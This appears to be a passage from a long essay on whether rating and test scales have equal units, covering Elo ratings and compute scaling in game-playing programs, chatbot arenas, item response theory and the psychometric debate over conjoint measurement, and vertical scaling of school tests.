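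The size of a gain depends on which scale is used. Climbing from 1000 to 1100 and climbing from 2000 to 2100 are equal gains in rating, since each multiplies the player's odds of winning by 1.8. In strength, the second gain is 316 times as large as the first. A steady rise in rating is exponential growth in strength, and the game results fit both descriptions equally well.

### Conditions that game results can test

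The Elo model makes a strong prediction about players who haven't met. If A beats B at odds of three to one, and B beats C at two to one, then A must beat C at six to one. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, state this condition in log-odds, which have to add up along any such chain. The ratings also have to track changes in the players' skill, and different groups of players have to play each other often enough for their ratings to share a scale.

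Rock-paper-scissors breaks the chain completely. Milder cycles occur in real games, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites research that found them among Go programs and even in human chess. Where there are cycles, a player's rating depends on who else is in the pool. Suppose Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper and Rock beats Scissors, each 75% of the time. If all players meet equally often, these three have equal ratings. If a fourth player joins who plays exactly like Rock, Paper gains another easy opponent and Scissors another hard one, so Paper ends up 88 points above Scissors, although nobody plays any differently.

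Elo can also get the order wrong when there is no cycle. In an example like those Bertrand and colleagues analyse, player 1 beats both of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. After 100 games between each pair, player 1 has 110 wins and player 2 has 140. Elo therefore ranks player 2 first, although player 1 wins most of their games against each other.

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested whether the Bradley-Terry model fits real games, using eight datasets that included chess, Go, tennis and votes on chatbot answers. For most datasets, they split the games at random, fitted ratings to one part, and added those ratings as extra information to a Bradley-Terry model of the other part. If the model were correct, the extra information wouldn't improve the fit by more than chance. The improvement was larger than that, and they rejected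 the model for all eight datasets, using a variant of the test for the chatbot votes.

With millions of games, however, a test can detect departures too small to matter. Elo and two similar systems still gave the best predictions in seven of the eight datasets, ahead of systems that give each player several numbers or track every pair separately. Tang and colleagues explain that most players have too few games to fit these more complex systems well. This is good evidence that ratings are useful for predicting the next game, but weaker evidence that the units stay equal across large rating gaps, because matchmaking usually pairs players of similar strength.

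### How the units drifted in chess

In chess, the same large rating gap has not always meant the same winning odds. Players with a 400-point lead scored 87% from 2008 to 2012 but only 79% from 2021 to 2023, according to Chess.com's *FIDE Mathematician Proposes Changes To Improve Rating Accuracy*. FIDE's own table, which differs slightly from the formula above, predicts 92%. The odds for a 400-point lead fell from 6.7:1 to 3.8:1, which by the formula correspond to leads of about 330 and 230 points. Results between weaker players were also closer than predicted. Players rated 1000 should have scored 8% against opponents rated about 1400, but they scored 19%, according to Sonas (2024), *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024*.

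One cause is that young players improve faster than their ratings. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023) describes an Indian player, Velpula Sarayu, who was still rated 1845 after the pandemic interrupted official play, and estimates her real strength at 2398. Each master who played her lost about 5 points just because her rating was out of date. The post also notes that a player who breaks even against opponents underrated by 400 points will stay underrated by 400 points. A whole region's ratings can therefore be too low without any game inside the region showing it.

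FIDE responded in 2024 by adding 0.40 × (2000 − rating) to every rating below 2000, a formula that ChessBase published. A rating of 1000 became 1400, 1500 became 1700, and 2000 stayed the same. The change preserved the order of ratings but shrank the gaps below 2000, where 100 old points became 60. A player improving at a steady pace on the old scale would therefore appear to speed up by two thirds on the new one after passing 2000.

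Average ratings were still falling in June 2025. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025) attributes this to the rating system, not to a decline in skill, but about 3,500 new players were joining each month, and newcomers with low ratings also lower the average. A player's rating also depends on their choice of opponents. Until recently, FIDE treated any gap above 400 points as exactly 400, so even a much stronger player gained something from each win. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, gained nine points from 11 wins against opponents rated as low as 1800.

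### Rating points per unit of computing power

Chess programs offer a long record of how ratings change with computing power. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected ratings and computing power for programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. For Go, a tenfold increase was associated with 246 more points. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had used an estimate of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed.

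The structure of the game helps explain why the inputs have to grow so fast. A program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and each extra level multiplies the number of positions. With ten moves to consider at every turn, looking four moves ahead means 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means a million. Another level would take ten times the computing power, which corresponds to 242 points at the historical rate. For a program that discarded all but three moves per turn, another level would take only three times the computing power, which corresponds to about 115 points. These figures come from an average over sixty years and don't measure the effect of search depth itself.

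That average also has weaknesses. Newer programs had better algorithms as well as faster machines, and the regression can't fully separate the two effects. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power, but they also cite a study which found that a modern program running on a single 1994 personal computer would have matched Kasparov. Their chess ratings combine two pools of games, against humans up to 2006 and between computers afterwards. For Go, they inferred many ratings from opponents' ranks and handicaps, using a conversion table.

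In a cleaner experiment, Jones (2021, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board and draws are impossible. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using the AlphaZero method, and Jones varied their size, training length and board size. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points to the best rating, on every board from 3×3 to 9×9.

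### Does this show diminishing returns?

Thompson and colleagues conclude that it takes exponential growth in computing power to get linear improvement, whereas economists typically assume a power law, in which output grows in proportion to some power of the input. The philosopher David Thorstad uses their data in an argument against an intelligence explosion. But for chess and Go, the contrast with a power law comes from the logarithm in the definition of the rating. If a rating rises by b points for every tenfold increase in computing power C, then

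R = a + b log₁₀ C, and therefore s = k · C^(b/400),

where a and k are constants. The same data that give a straight line in ratings give a power law in strength, as Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, pointed out. They found such power laws for AlphaZero programs that play Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

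| Data | Points per tenfold compute | Points per doubling | Tenfold compute multiplies the odds by | Exponent b/400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Deep Blue team | 200 | 60 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| Chess, Thompson and colleagues | 242 | 73 | 4.0 | 0.61 |
| Go, Thompson and colleagues | 246 | 74 | 4.1 | 0.62 |
| Hex, Jones | 500 | 151 | 18 | 1.25 |

An exponent below 1 means diminishing returns in strength, since ten times the computing power multiplies the odds by less than ten. That is the case for chess and Go. In Hex the exponent is above 1, so returns in strength increase, although the chart of ratings against computing power shows the same "exponential input for linear output" as in chess. (The inputs differ, since the Hex figure counts training and the chess figure counts positions searched per second.)

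Jones compares Hex to a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with n draws beats a player with m draws with probability n/(n + m), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with computing power as strength. Every unit of computing power adds the same amount of strength, but each tenfold increase adds only 400 rating points. Someone who looked only at the ratings would therefore report steeply diminishing returns.

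Thompson and colleagues also estimate a power law for the ratings themselves, with an exponent of 0.05 for both chess and Go. They take this as a sign that an extra unit of computing power now has much less effect than it used to. But this exponent depends on where the rating scale puts its zero, which is arbitrary. At a rating of 2100, their straight-line fit for chess implies an exponent of 0.05. If all ratings were 1,000 points lower, the same program would have an exponent of about 0.10, and if they were 1,000 points higher, it would be 0.03. The exponents in the table above don't change when the zero moves.

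### Near-perfect play

Further training stops raising a network's rating once the network plays perfectly. On boards up to 9×9, Jones could compare his networks with MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly at those sizes. The best ratings levelled off once the networks matched MoHex. The gap between random and perfect play depends on the game, and is about 2,000 Elo points for Hex on a 9×9 board.

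In chess, draws shrink rating gaps before any player reaches the rating ceiling. Suppose the better of two engines never loses. If it wins 10% of the games and draws the rest, it scores 55% and leads by 35 points. If both engines improve until it wins only 2% of the games, its lead shrinks to 7 points. Organisers of engine tournaments often use unbalanced starting positions to reduce draws, and the rating gaps then depend partly on which positions they choose. A smaller gain per doubling of computing power among top engines could therefore come from draws, and wouldn't prove that more computing power had stopped leading to better moves.

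Nobody knows exactly how high chess ratings can go. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* measures how often players choose one of a strong program's top three moves. Above a rating of 2000, this share rises roughly in a straight line, which would reach 100% near a rating of 4000. In 2021, the engine Stockfish 13 was rated 3547, while the human record was 2882. By the formula, that gap means odds of 46 to one in the engine's favor, but the engine earned its rating against other engines, so the comparison assumes that the engine and human rating scales have the same zero point.

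### Chatbot arenas

Chatbot arenas apply the same mathematics to votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A 400-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model's answers at odds of ten to one. Tang and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million of these comparisons between 129 models. They rejected the Bradley-Terry model here too, but predictions from Elo were slightly more accurate than those from each pair's own record. All the predictions were weak, and Elo did only about as well as a perfect forecaster would if the favourite received 63% of the votes in every pairing.

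The meaning of the odds depends on the prompts and the voters. Suppose two models answer 80% of prompts equally well, so votes on those split evenly, and the better model wins every vote on the remaining 20%, which are harder. It then wins 60% of all votes, a lead of 70 Elo points. Its lead can't grow on this mix of prompts, even if its answers to the hard ones become far better. If the share of hard prompts doubles, the lead grows to 147 points, though neither model has changed. Easy prompts pull the result toward an even split, as draws do in chess.

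Style can produce a lead of the same size. If two models give equally accurate answers, but 60% of voters prefer one model's answers because they are longer or better formatted, that model also leads by 70 points. Voters can also miss real differences, for instance when one of two mathematical proofs contains an error that only a specialist would notice. An arena measures its visitors' preferences, which matter a great deal to a company that sells chatbots to similar people, but it is less informative about work those visitors can't check.

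Ratings can also depend on which models are entered. If a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the one with the highest rating, that rating will tend to be too high. When the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the published rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Where preferences contain cycles, adding many near-copies of one model can also shift all the ratings, as adding the second Rock player did.

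### From winning more often to being more capable

In chess, a higher rating comes close to meaning greater ability, because the aim is to win. But it leaves out part of what people mean by playing well. An engine that never blunders can dominate human opponents while finding few moves they couldn't have found, and the odds of winning don't distinguish avoiding blunders from finding such moves.

For most other purposes, winning odds don't measure how much more capable one player is than another, as Jones's toy game shows. If the random numbers lie between 0 and 1 and stand for the quality of a player's best plan, the average quality is 0.50 with one draw, 0.91 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. Going from ten draws to a hundred multiplies the odds by ten but improves the average plan by only 0.08. On a scale that put far more distance between the very best plans, the improvement could be very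 large. Changing the scale this way wouldn't change the winner of any game, because the winner depends only on which plan is better and not on how much better it is.

In weather forecasting, one of the practical fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, ten times the computing power went with a reduction of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts. The gain is small partly because doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. Suppose one forecaster is always wrong by 3.0 degrees and a competitor by 2.9. The competitor would win every day, so its Elo lead would grow without limit, but a farmer who switched to it would get forecasts only a tenth of a degree more accurate.

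A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that found oil. The estimate is rough because it covers one company and depends on a correction for oil getting harder to find. But it measures successful wells, whose value doesn't depend on whether a rival's computer would have chosen a better site. Winning odds are relevant when the work is itself a contest, such as bidding for drilling rights or attacking and defending computer networks. A small advantage in skill can decide who gets most of the reward there, and a rating from similar contests would be a reasonable guide to who is likely to get it.

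## When a test can have equal units: the dispute in psychometrics

Item response theory (IRT) applies the mathematics of Elo ratings to tests, with each question as an opponent and its difficulty as a rating. It is the central theory in modern psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities and traits. Its users often say that its scores have equal units. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about this for decades, and the same arguments apply to any AI index built with IRT.

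### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest item response model in 1960. If a person has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the log-odds of a correct answer are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b.

The two-parameter model also gives each question a discrimination a, which sets how steeply success rises with ability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b).

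Suppose Bob has ability 0 and Ann has ability 1. They answer an easy question with difficulty −1 and a hard one with difficulty 1. In the two-parameter model, the easy question has a discrimination of 0.5 and the hard one has a discrimination of 2. The table gives the log-odds of a correct answer, with the probability in brackets.

| | Rasch, easy | Rasch, hard | Two-parameter, easy | Two-parameter, hard |
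|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 (73%) | −1 (27%) | 0.5 (62%) | −2 (12%) |
| Ann | 2 (88%) | 0 (50%) | 1 (73%) | 0 (50%) |
| Ann's lead in log-odds | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the Rasch model, Ann's chance of a correct answer is 15 percentage points higher than Bob's on the easy question and 23 points higher on the hard one, but her lead in log-odds is one unit on both. That lead would be the same on any other question that fits the model, so the comparison doesn't depend on which questions the test contains. Rasch called this property specific objectivity.

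This property disappears when the questions have unequal discriminations. Ann's lead in log-odds is now four times as large on the hard question as on the easy one. Even the order of difficulty can change, since someone with ability 3 would have an 88% chance of answering the "easy" question correctly and a 98% chance on the "hard" one.

In the two-parameter model, which Epoch AI uses for its index, equal gains in ability still add equal log-odds on any single question, so the model has equal units in that limited sense. But in both models, the equal units come from assuming a logistic curve. If someone stretches the ability scale unevenly and bends the curve to match, the model predicts exactly the same answers, so evidence for equal units has to come from outside the formula.

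### Getting units from order alone

Physicists can show that weight has equal units by weighing two lumps of clay together, but nobody can combine two people's mathematical abilities and compare the result with a third person's. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that interval scales, which have equal units, are possible without such an operation. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, uses only the order of results that depend on two factors, such as a person's ability and a question's easiness.

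Suppose three people have these chances of answering three questions correctly:

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Eve | 35% | 45% | 65% |
| Fay | 50% | 70% | 80% |

We want to give each person a number for ability and each question a number for easiness, so that the nine sums fall in the same order as the nine percentages. This requires people to rank in the same order on every question, and questions to rank in the same order for every person. Measurement theorists call this requirement single cancellation, and the table satisfies it.

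Double cancellation is a stricter test. Eve does better on the hard question (35%) than Dan does on the medium one (30%), so her advantage over Dan is larger than the step from medium to hard. Fay does better on the medium question (70%) than Eve does on the easy one (65%), so her advantage over Eve is larger than the step from easy to medium. If these differences can be added, Fay must do better on the hard question than Dan does on the easy one. But she scores 50% and he scores 60%, so no set of numbers for the people and the questions can reproduce this table by addition.

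In symbols, with abilities a₁, a₂, a₃ and easiness values e₁, e₂, e₃, the condition is that

a₂ + e₁ > a₁ + e₂ and a₃ + e₂ > a₂ + e₃ together imply a₃ + e₁ > a₁ + e₃.

Adding the first two inequalities and cancelling a₂ and e₂ from both sides gives the third. Longer chains of inequalities give further conditions of the same kind.

If Dan scored 40% on the easy question instead of 60%, the table would pass. Abilities of 0, 3 and 6 and easiness values of 0, 2 and 4 would then put all nine results in the right order. But the order would also be right if Fay's ability were 5.5 or 6.5, so this small table can't show whether the gap between Eve and Fay is larger than the gap between Dan and Eve.

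A larger table narrows the choice because differences in easiness between questions can be used to measure differences in ability between people. Suppose Eve does exactly as well on one question as Dan does on a slightly easier one. The gap between their abilities then equals the gap in easiness between the questions. If a third person does exactly as well on the harder question as Eve does on the easier one, that person is ahead of Eve by the same amount. Repeating the comparison produces a series of people equally spaced in ability. Luce and Tukey proved that if the ordering conditions hold and suitable matches always exist, only the zero and the size of the unit remain free. This puts both ability and easiness on interval scales without assuming a logistic curve.

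The theorem assumes that the two factors combine by addition. Replacing every number x with eˣ makes them combine by multiplication instead, and the order stays the same. Equal steps in the old numbers become equal ratios in the new ones, as with Elo ratings and strengths. So even a perfect table doesn't determine which of the two scales to use, although addition is the usual convention.

### Testing the conditions on real data

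In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of a person's ability and the question's easiness. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, therefore argued that the model is a practical form of conjoint measurement that allows for chance. They tested this on two datasets. One covered nine facts about each of 490 released convicts, such as recent employment and drug history, which the US Board of Parole used to predict success on parole. The other came from an intelligence test taken by 1,094 Danish army recruits, and Rasch had judged that his model described these data well.

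For each data set, Perline and colleagues grouped people by total score and tabulated the share of each group that passed each item. They then checked every block of three rows and three columns for double cancellation. In the more demanding direction of the test, 24% of the testable blocks failed in the parole data and 11% in the recruits' data. An earlier study of perceived loudness had found failure rates between 0.2% and 2.6%.

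A few of the groups contained only 10 or 15 people, so some of these failures must be due to chance, but Perline and colleagues had no way to calculate how many. The routine check of overall fit also missed a problem in the parole data, where the fit statistic was excellent even though six of the nine items changed in difficulty between low and high scorers. Assuming a logistic curve, however, made little difference to the ability estimates. When a program instead searched for whichever rising curve made the data most nearly additive, its estimates correlated at 0.99 or higher with the Rasch estimates in both data sets.

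In 2001 George Karabatsos published a Bayesian method that accounts for chance. It estimates success rates that obey the ordering conditions and tests whether the observed answers are compatible with them. Domingue (2012), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved this method and checked that it could distinguish simulated data that met the conditions from data that didn't. He then applied it to a real test scale, which failed even though it had passed under Karabatsos's version. Domingue's 2014 article of the same title evaluated the improved method in further simulations and applied it to a reading test designed to have equal units.

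Andrew Kyngdon ran a similar check on data from the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading ability. The data fitted the Rasch model, but the cancellation conditions held only in certain circumstances. According to *Measurement and Mind*, a similarly sceptical article, he concluded that a good fit may show only that abilities can be ordered.

A scale that fails the conditions can still be useful. When Domingue applied the Rasch model to simulated data that didn't follow it, the scale squeezed low abilities together, but this had little effect on conclusions about schools and teaching programmes. The more common problem is that researchers often assume interval scales and rarely verify them, as *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* notes. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, adds that the conditions are hard to confirm,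 which matters to schools that judge teachers by their pupils' gains.

### Units that depend on random error

The psychologist Joel Michell objects that the units of item response models describe random error, not ability. *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (Michell, 2004) treats a person's performance at the moment of answering a question as their ability plus a random error. The answer is correct if that performance reaches the question's difficulty. Without the error, a correct answer would show only that the person's ability is at least as high as the difficulty. Such a test, called a Guttman scale, can rank people but not measure the gaps between them.

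If the error follows a logistic distribution with spread s, the log-odds of success are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (θ − b) / s.

When s is 1, a lead of one unit in ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. If better testing conditions cut s to 0.5, the same lead multiplies them by 7.4. As s approaches zero, every answer becomes certain and only the order of people and questions remains. Michell calls this the Rasch paradox because removing error, which should improve a measurement, turns an interval scale into an ordinal one. Other psychometricians have disputed that this is a paradox, and *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* (Michell, 2014) defends the claim that it is one.

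A uniform change in the error matters little, since halving s for everyone doubles every gap and leaves their ratios unchanged. But suppose Ann is as far above Bob as Cleo is above Ann, and stronger people answer more consistently. The gap between Ann and Cleo will then look larger than the gap between Bob and Ann. To correct for this, a researcher would have to know how the error varies, but can't separate that variation from differences in ability using the answers alone. Michell therefore concludes that test results support only an order unless the cancellation conditions hold.

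*Measurement and Mind* uses a simulation to show that a good fit to the Rasch model can be misleading. It starts with 1,000 simulated people whose answers to ten questions form a perfect Guttman scale, then replaces a growing share of the answers with random ones. A standard test rejects the model when up to about 35% of the data is random, but from about 65% onwards the model appears to fit perfectly. Even pure coin tosses fit, because the model can treat all the people as equally able and all the questions as equally hard. However, the scores become less reliable as the randomness increases, so checking reliability as well as fit would reveal the problem.

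### Michell's charge and the replies

Michell had already made a broader accusation in 2000, when he called psychometrics a pathological science. He argued that psychometricians assume mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing this, and that they disguise the omission. To see whether item response theory was any better, he later examined six textbooks. They discussed many reasons a model might not fit, but none mentioned the possibility that the attribute might not be a quantity. He also pointed to cases where item response models fit data well even though the design was purely ordinal, including answers to questions based on Jean Piaget's stages of child development.

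In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) accept much of the charge against classical test theory, the older approach that analyses total scores, but reject it for item response models. Classical test theory defines a person's true score as the average over endless independent repetitions of the test. Nobody can carry these out, so no result could contradict the theory. Item response models start from the hypothesis that a latent trait explains the answers. Researchers derive predictions from this hypothesis and compare them with data, and the models often fail.

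Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that such a test can't isolate the hypothesis of equal units. The test also depends on the assumptions that only one ability matters and that the curve has the right shape, and a poor fit doesn't show which assumption is wrong. They argue that this is normal in science, because researchers always test hypotheses in groups. Michell answers that scientists can still test one hypothesis if they are confident of the others, and that psychometricians tend to discard test questions that don't fit instead of doubting that the ability is a quantity.

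Borsboom and Mellenbergh also deny that a real quantity has to produce an additive table. For example, some very able people may overthink a simple question and get it wrong, which makes that question harder for them than for others. The table would then fail the cancellation tests, even though ability could still be a quantity. This is a fair objection to defining measurement by these tests. But it weakens the case for equal units in practice, because anyone who sets the tests aside needs another way to find out whether the units are equal.

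Kyngdon raises a different objection, that conjoint measurement concerns relations between observable things, while the Rasch model assigns numbers to probabilities, which nobody observes. Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, agree that fitting the model doesn't automatically yield conjoint measurement, but maintain that it could in principle. Vessonen, in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement*, reaches a similar position. The Rasch model predicts tables that satisfy the cancellation conditions, so a good fit is some evidence for an interval scale, though it doesn't prove one. That seems right, provided the fit test could have detected a failure.

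### What statisticians object to

Some statisticians think that scale types matter less than Stevens claimed. In 1953 the psychometrician Frederic Lord told a story about a professor who sells football shirt numbers from a machine. When the first-year students complain that their numbers are too low, a statistician averages the numbers and finds that chance is very unlikely to explain such a low average. The statistician uses the average to answer a sensible question about the machine, even though on Stevens's account shirt numbers are mere labels and averaging them makes no sense.

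Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson argued in 1993 that a number's scale type depends on the question someone uses it to answer. They described a reception where guests received numbered raffle tickets in order of arrival. When 126 won, guests could use the number as a label to check whether they held the winning ticket, as a rank to work out whether they had arrived before or after the winner, and as a count to infer that at least 126 people had come.

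Both examples are good reasons against using a scale's type to rule out calculations. But the average in Lord's story doesn't measure how well anyone plays football, and a straight line through test scores doesn't by itself show that ability grew by equal amounts.

### Temperature as a model

A more promising defence is that a scale's units become justified over time if the scale supports simple laws. The usual example is temperature, whose history the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early instrument makers marked two fixed points on a thermometer, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the distance between them into equal parts. This assumed that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. The Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave had a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer, both made by Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit, that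 gave different readings because, as *Measurement and Mind* explains, the two liquids' rates of expansion change differently with temperature.

Nobody could check directly which liquid expanded evenly, because that required a thermometer already known to be correct. In the nineteenth century the physicist Henri Victor Regnault instead tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when they contained air at different densities. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular liquid or gas. Temperature now appears in laws about gases, engines and radiation, and stretching its scale arbitrarily would complicate all of them.

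This history supports optimism about ability scales, since physicists used thermometers productively long before they could justify the units. A capability scale could pass something like Regnault's test if scales built from separate sets of questions gave the same relative sizes of gaps between systems, as well as the same ranking. But all the scales might still share the same distortion. Thomson went further with temperature by using the theory of heat to single out one numbering as the natural one, and ability scales have no comparable theory.

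### Mokken scaling

In 1971 the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken proposed an approach with weaker assumptions. Mokken scaling still assumes a single latent trait, but it doesn't require all questions to share a particular curve. Each question's curve can have any shape, as long as the chance of a correct answer never falls as ability rises. A stricter version also requires that the curves don't cross, so that the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone.

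To check whether the questions belong together, the method counts cases in which someone gets a harder question right and an easier one wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 people answer an easy question correctly and 40 answer a hard one correctly. If the answers were unrelated, we would expect 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 people to get only the hard one right. If only 2 people do, Mokken's coefficient is

H = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

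A coefficient of 1 means there are no such reversals, and 0 means there are as many as chance would produce. By convention, researchers require at least 0.3.

If the model holds, people with higher total scores tend to have more of the trait. But any order-preserving renumbering of ability fits equally well, because each curve can change shape to compensate. Even the stricter version doesn't create equal units. The first table for Dan, Eve and Fay satisfies it, because people and questions both keep the same order throughout, but no additive scale fits that table. A researcher who doesn't trust the logistic curve and uses Mokken scaling instead can therefore still rank people, but can't tell how far apart they are.

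### Moving tests from people to AI systems

A test item's difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular population responds to it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers therefore can't give AI systems a test calibrated on people and assume that the score means the same thing. That assumption requires measurement invariance, which means that people and AI systems with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of giving each answer.

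Suppose that counting the letters in a long word is easier for most people than answering a question about an obscure law, but harder for a language model. A table that includes both people and the model then fails single cancellation, because the order of difficulty isn't the same for everyone in it. The gap between the model's total score and a person's depends on the mix of questions, as it did for the two models in the algebra and geometry example.

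Matching scores don't solve the problem either. Sühr and colleagues give an example from personality tests. People rate statements from 1 to 5, and in one reference sample their average scores on the main traits fell between 2.89 and 3.66. Some statements have reversed wording, so that agreeing lowers the score. A language model that gives the same answer to every statement can therefore score near the middle of the scale, and its profile looks human even though its answers don't depend on what the statements say.

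Calibrating a test on AI systems instead of people avoids this mismatch, but invariance must then hold between models. Companies train their models with different data and methods, so a question's difficulty for this year's models may not carry over to next year's.

A researcher can ask an AI model the same question a thousand times, each time in a fresh session with no memory of the others, and estimate every percentage in the table directly. Perline and colleagues pointed out that a person asked the same question many times won't give independent answers, which is why they had to group people by total score. Asking models repeatedly would make cancellation tests much more precise. But the variation between runs depends partly on a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, so changing that setting could change the gaps between models in log-odds. With no randomness, each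 model would get each question either always right or always wrong, and researchers couldn't calculate a gap in log-odds.

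## What school testing found about measuring growth

Schools want to know how much a child learns from one year to the next, so the dispute over equal units matters to them in practice. One test can't cover all the years, because most of its questions would be too hard for the youngest children or too easy for the oldest. Publishers write a separate test for each grade and connect the tests so all the scores lie on one scale. Psychometricians call this vertical scaling. AI researchers do something similar when they join an older, easier benchmark to a newer, harder one.

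### Linking tests through shared questions

The usual method is to put some of the same questions on the tests for neighbouring grades. Briggs's *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* uses an example with simulated pupils whose true abilities are known. Each of grades 3 to 6 has 1,000 pupils and a 20-question test, and tests for neighbouring grades share ten questions.

1. Fit a Rasch model to each grade separately. The software sets the average ability in every grade to zero, so the result is four scales with four different zeros.
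2. Compare the questions that grades 3 and 4 share. On average they come out 0.82 units of log-odds easier on the grade 4 scale. The questions are identical, so the average fourth-grader must be 0.82 units ahead of the average third-grader.
3. Do the same for the other neighbouring grades. The steps are 0.57 from grade 4 to grade 5 and 0.40 from grade 5 to grade 6.
4. Add up the steps. On the grade 3 scale, the averages for the four grades are 0, 0.82, 1.38 and 1.78.

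The true averages were 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8, so the method recovered both the growth and its slowdown. But the simulated answers came from a Rasch model, and real questions can behave differently. A question about fractions may be very hard for pupils before their teacher covers fractions and easy afterwards, while other questions on the same test hardly change in difficulty. And because the method adds the steps together, an error in one step shifts the estimates for every later grade.

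*Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* (Student, Briggs and Davis, 2025) compared ways of linking real mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7 onto a common scale. Growth looked much larger when grades were linked through questions from the upper grade's test than through questions from the lower grade's test, and a mixture gave results in between. The upper-grade questions also seemed less comparable across grades. Part of the difficulty is that growth has more than one meaning. *Scaling* (Tong and Kolen, 2010) distinguishes growth across a whole subject from growth in the material that suits a particular grade, and the two tend to differ in subjects that follow the school curriculum closely.

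### Do pupils spread out or draw together?

An older method of linking grades, devised by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, assumes that ability follows a bell curve within each grade. If 84% of third-graders answer a question correctly, its difficulty lies one standard deviation (a measure of spread) below the third-grade average. Questions given to both grades then show how far apart the grades are and how their spreads compare. If two questions lie one standard deviation apart for third-graders but only 0.8 apart for fourth-graders, the fourth-graders' abilities are 1.25 times as spread out.

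In 1981 the publisher CTB/McGraw-Hill switched its Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills from Thurstone's method to item response theory. Wendy Yen, who worked there, published the new scale's results in 1986, and Ballou reprints them. These are some of the grades:

| Grade | Reading, average | Reading, standard deviation | Computation, average | Computation, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
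| 1 | 488 | 85 | 390 | 158 |
| 2 | 579 | 78 | 576 | 77 |
| 4 | 652 | 60 | 676 | 35 |
| 8 | 724 | 54 | 728 | 23 |
| 12 | 773 | 55 | 741 | 20 |

Taken literally, the scores imply that pupils gained 186 points in computation between grades 1 and 2 but only 13 points between grades 8 and 12, and that the spread in their computation abilities fell by 87%.

*Item Response Theory, Vertical Scaling, and Something's Awry* (Clemans, 1993) found the same pattern in another widely used series of reading tests. The spread of scores was largest in grade 1 and shrank in later grades, whereas it had grown in earlier editions, which used Thurstone's method. Clemans thought the older result was right, because the gaps between children who learn at different speeds should widen over time. He tried item response theory and Thurstone's method on a quantity with known units, the body weights of children aged 6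 to 17, and Thurstone's method reproduced the true distributions more accurately.

Yen, Burket and Fitzpatrick (1995), in *Response to Clemans*, answered that Clemans's simulation was unrealistic and biased against item response theory, and that other simulations had shown the theory's scales to be accurate. They added that his concerns were irrelevant to the vast majority of uses of the tests. This is reasonable when a school only wants to compare pupils with others in their grade. Clemans (1995), in *Reply to Yen, Burket, and Fitzpatrick*, went back to the publisher's data for pupils who took the same test at the beginning and end of a school year. The variance had increased in 67 of 77 comparisons. Using the same test avoids any error from linking different tests, but it doesn't settle the question of units, because renumbering the scores on a single test can also change which of two groups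 has more widely spread scores.

Both sides could be describing the same children correctly, as data on height show. *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997) used records of 160 boys and expressed each boy's height both in centimetres and as the age at which it would be typical. Between ages 14 and 18, the standard deviation fell from 7.9 to 6.5 centimetres as late developers caught up. When height was expressed in years, the standard deviation rose from 1.8 to 3.9, because boys grow so little by then that a small difference in height corresponds to several years of growth.

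Whether the spread in pupils' ability grows with age can depend on the scale used to measure it. Schulz and Nicewander assumed that the spread stays constant from grade 1 to grade 12 while average growth slows. When they converted the abilities into grade equivalents, a scale on which the median pupil gains one unit a year by definition, the standard deviation rose from 0.68 to 2.0 over those grades.

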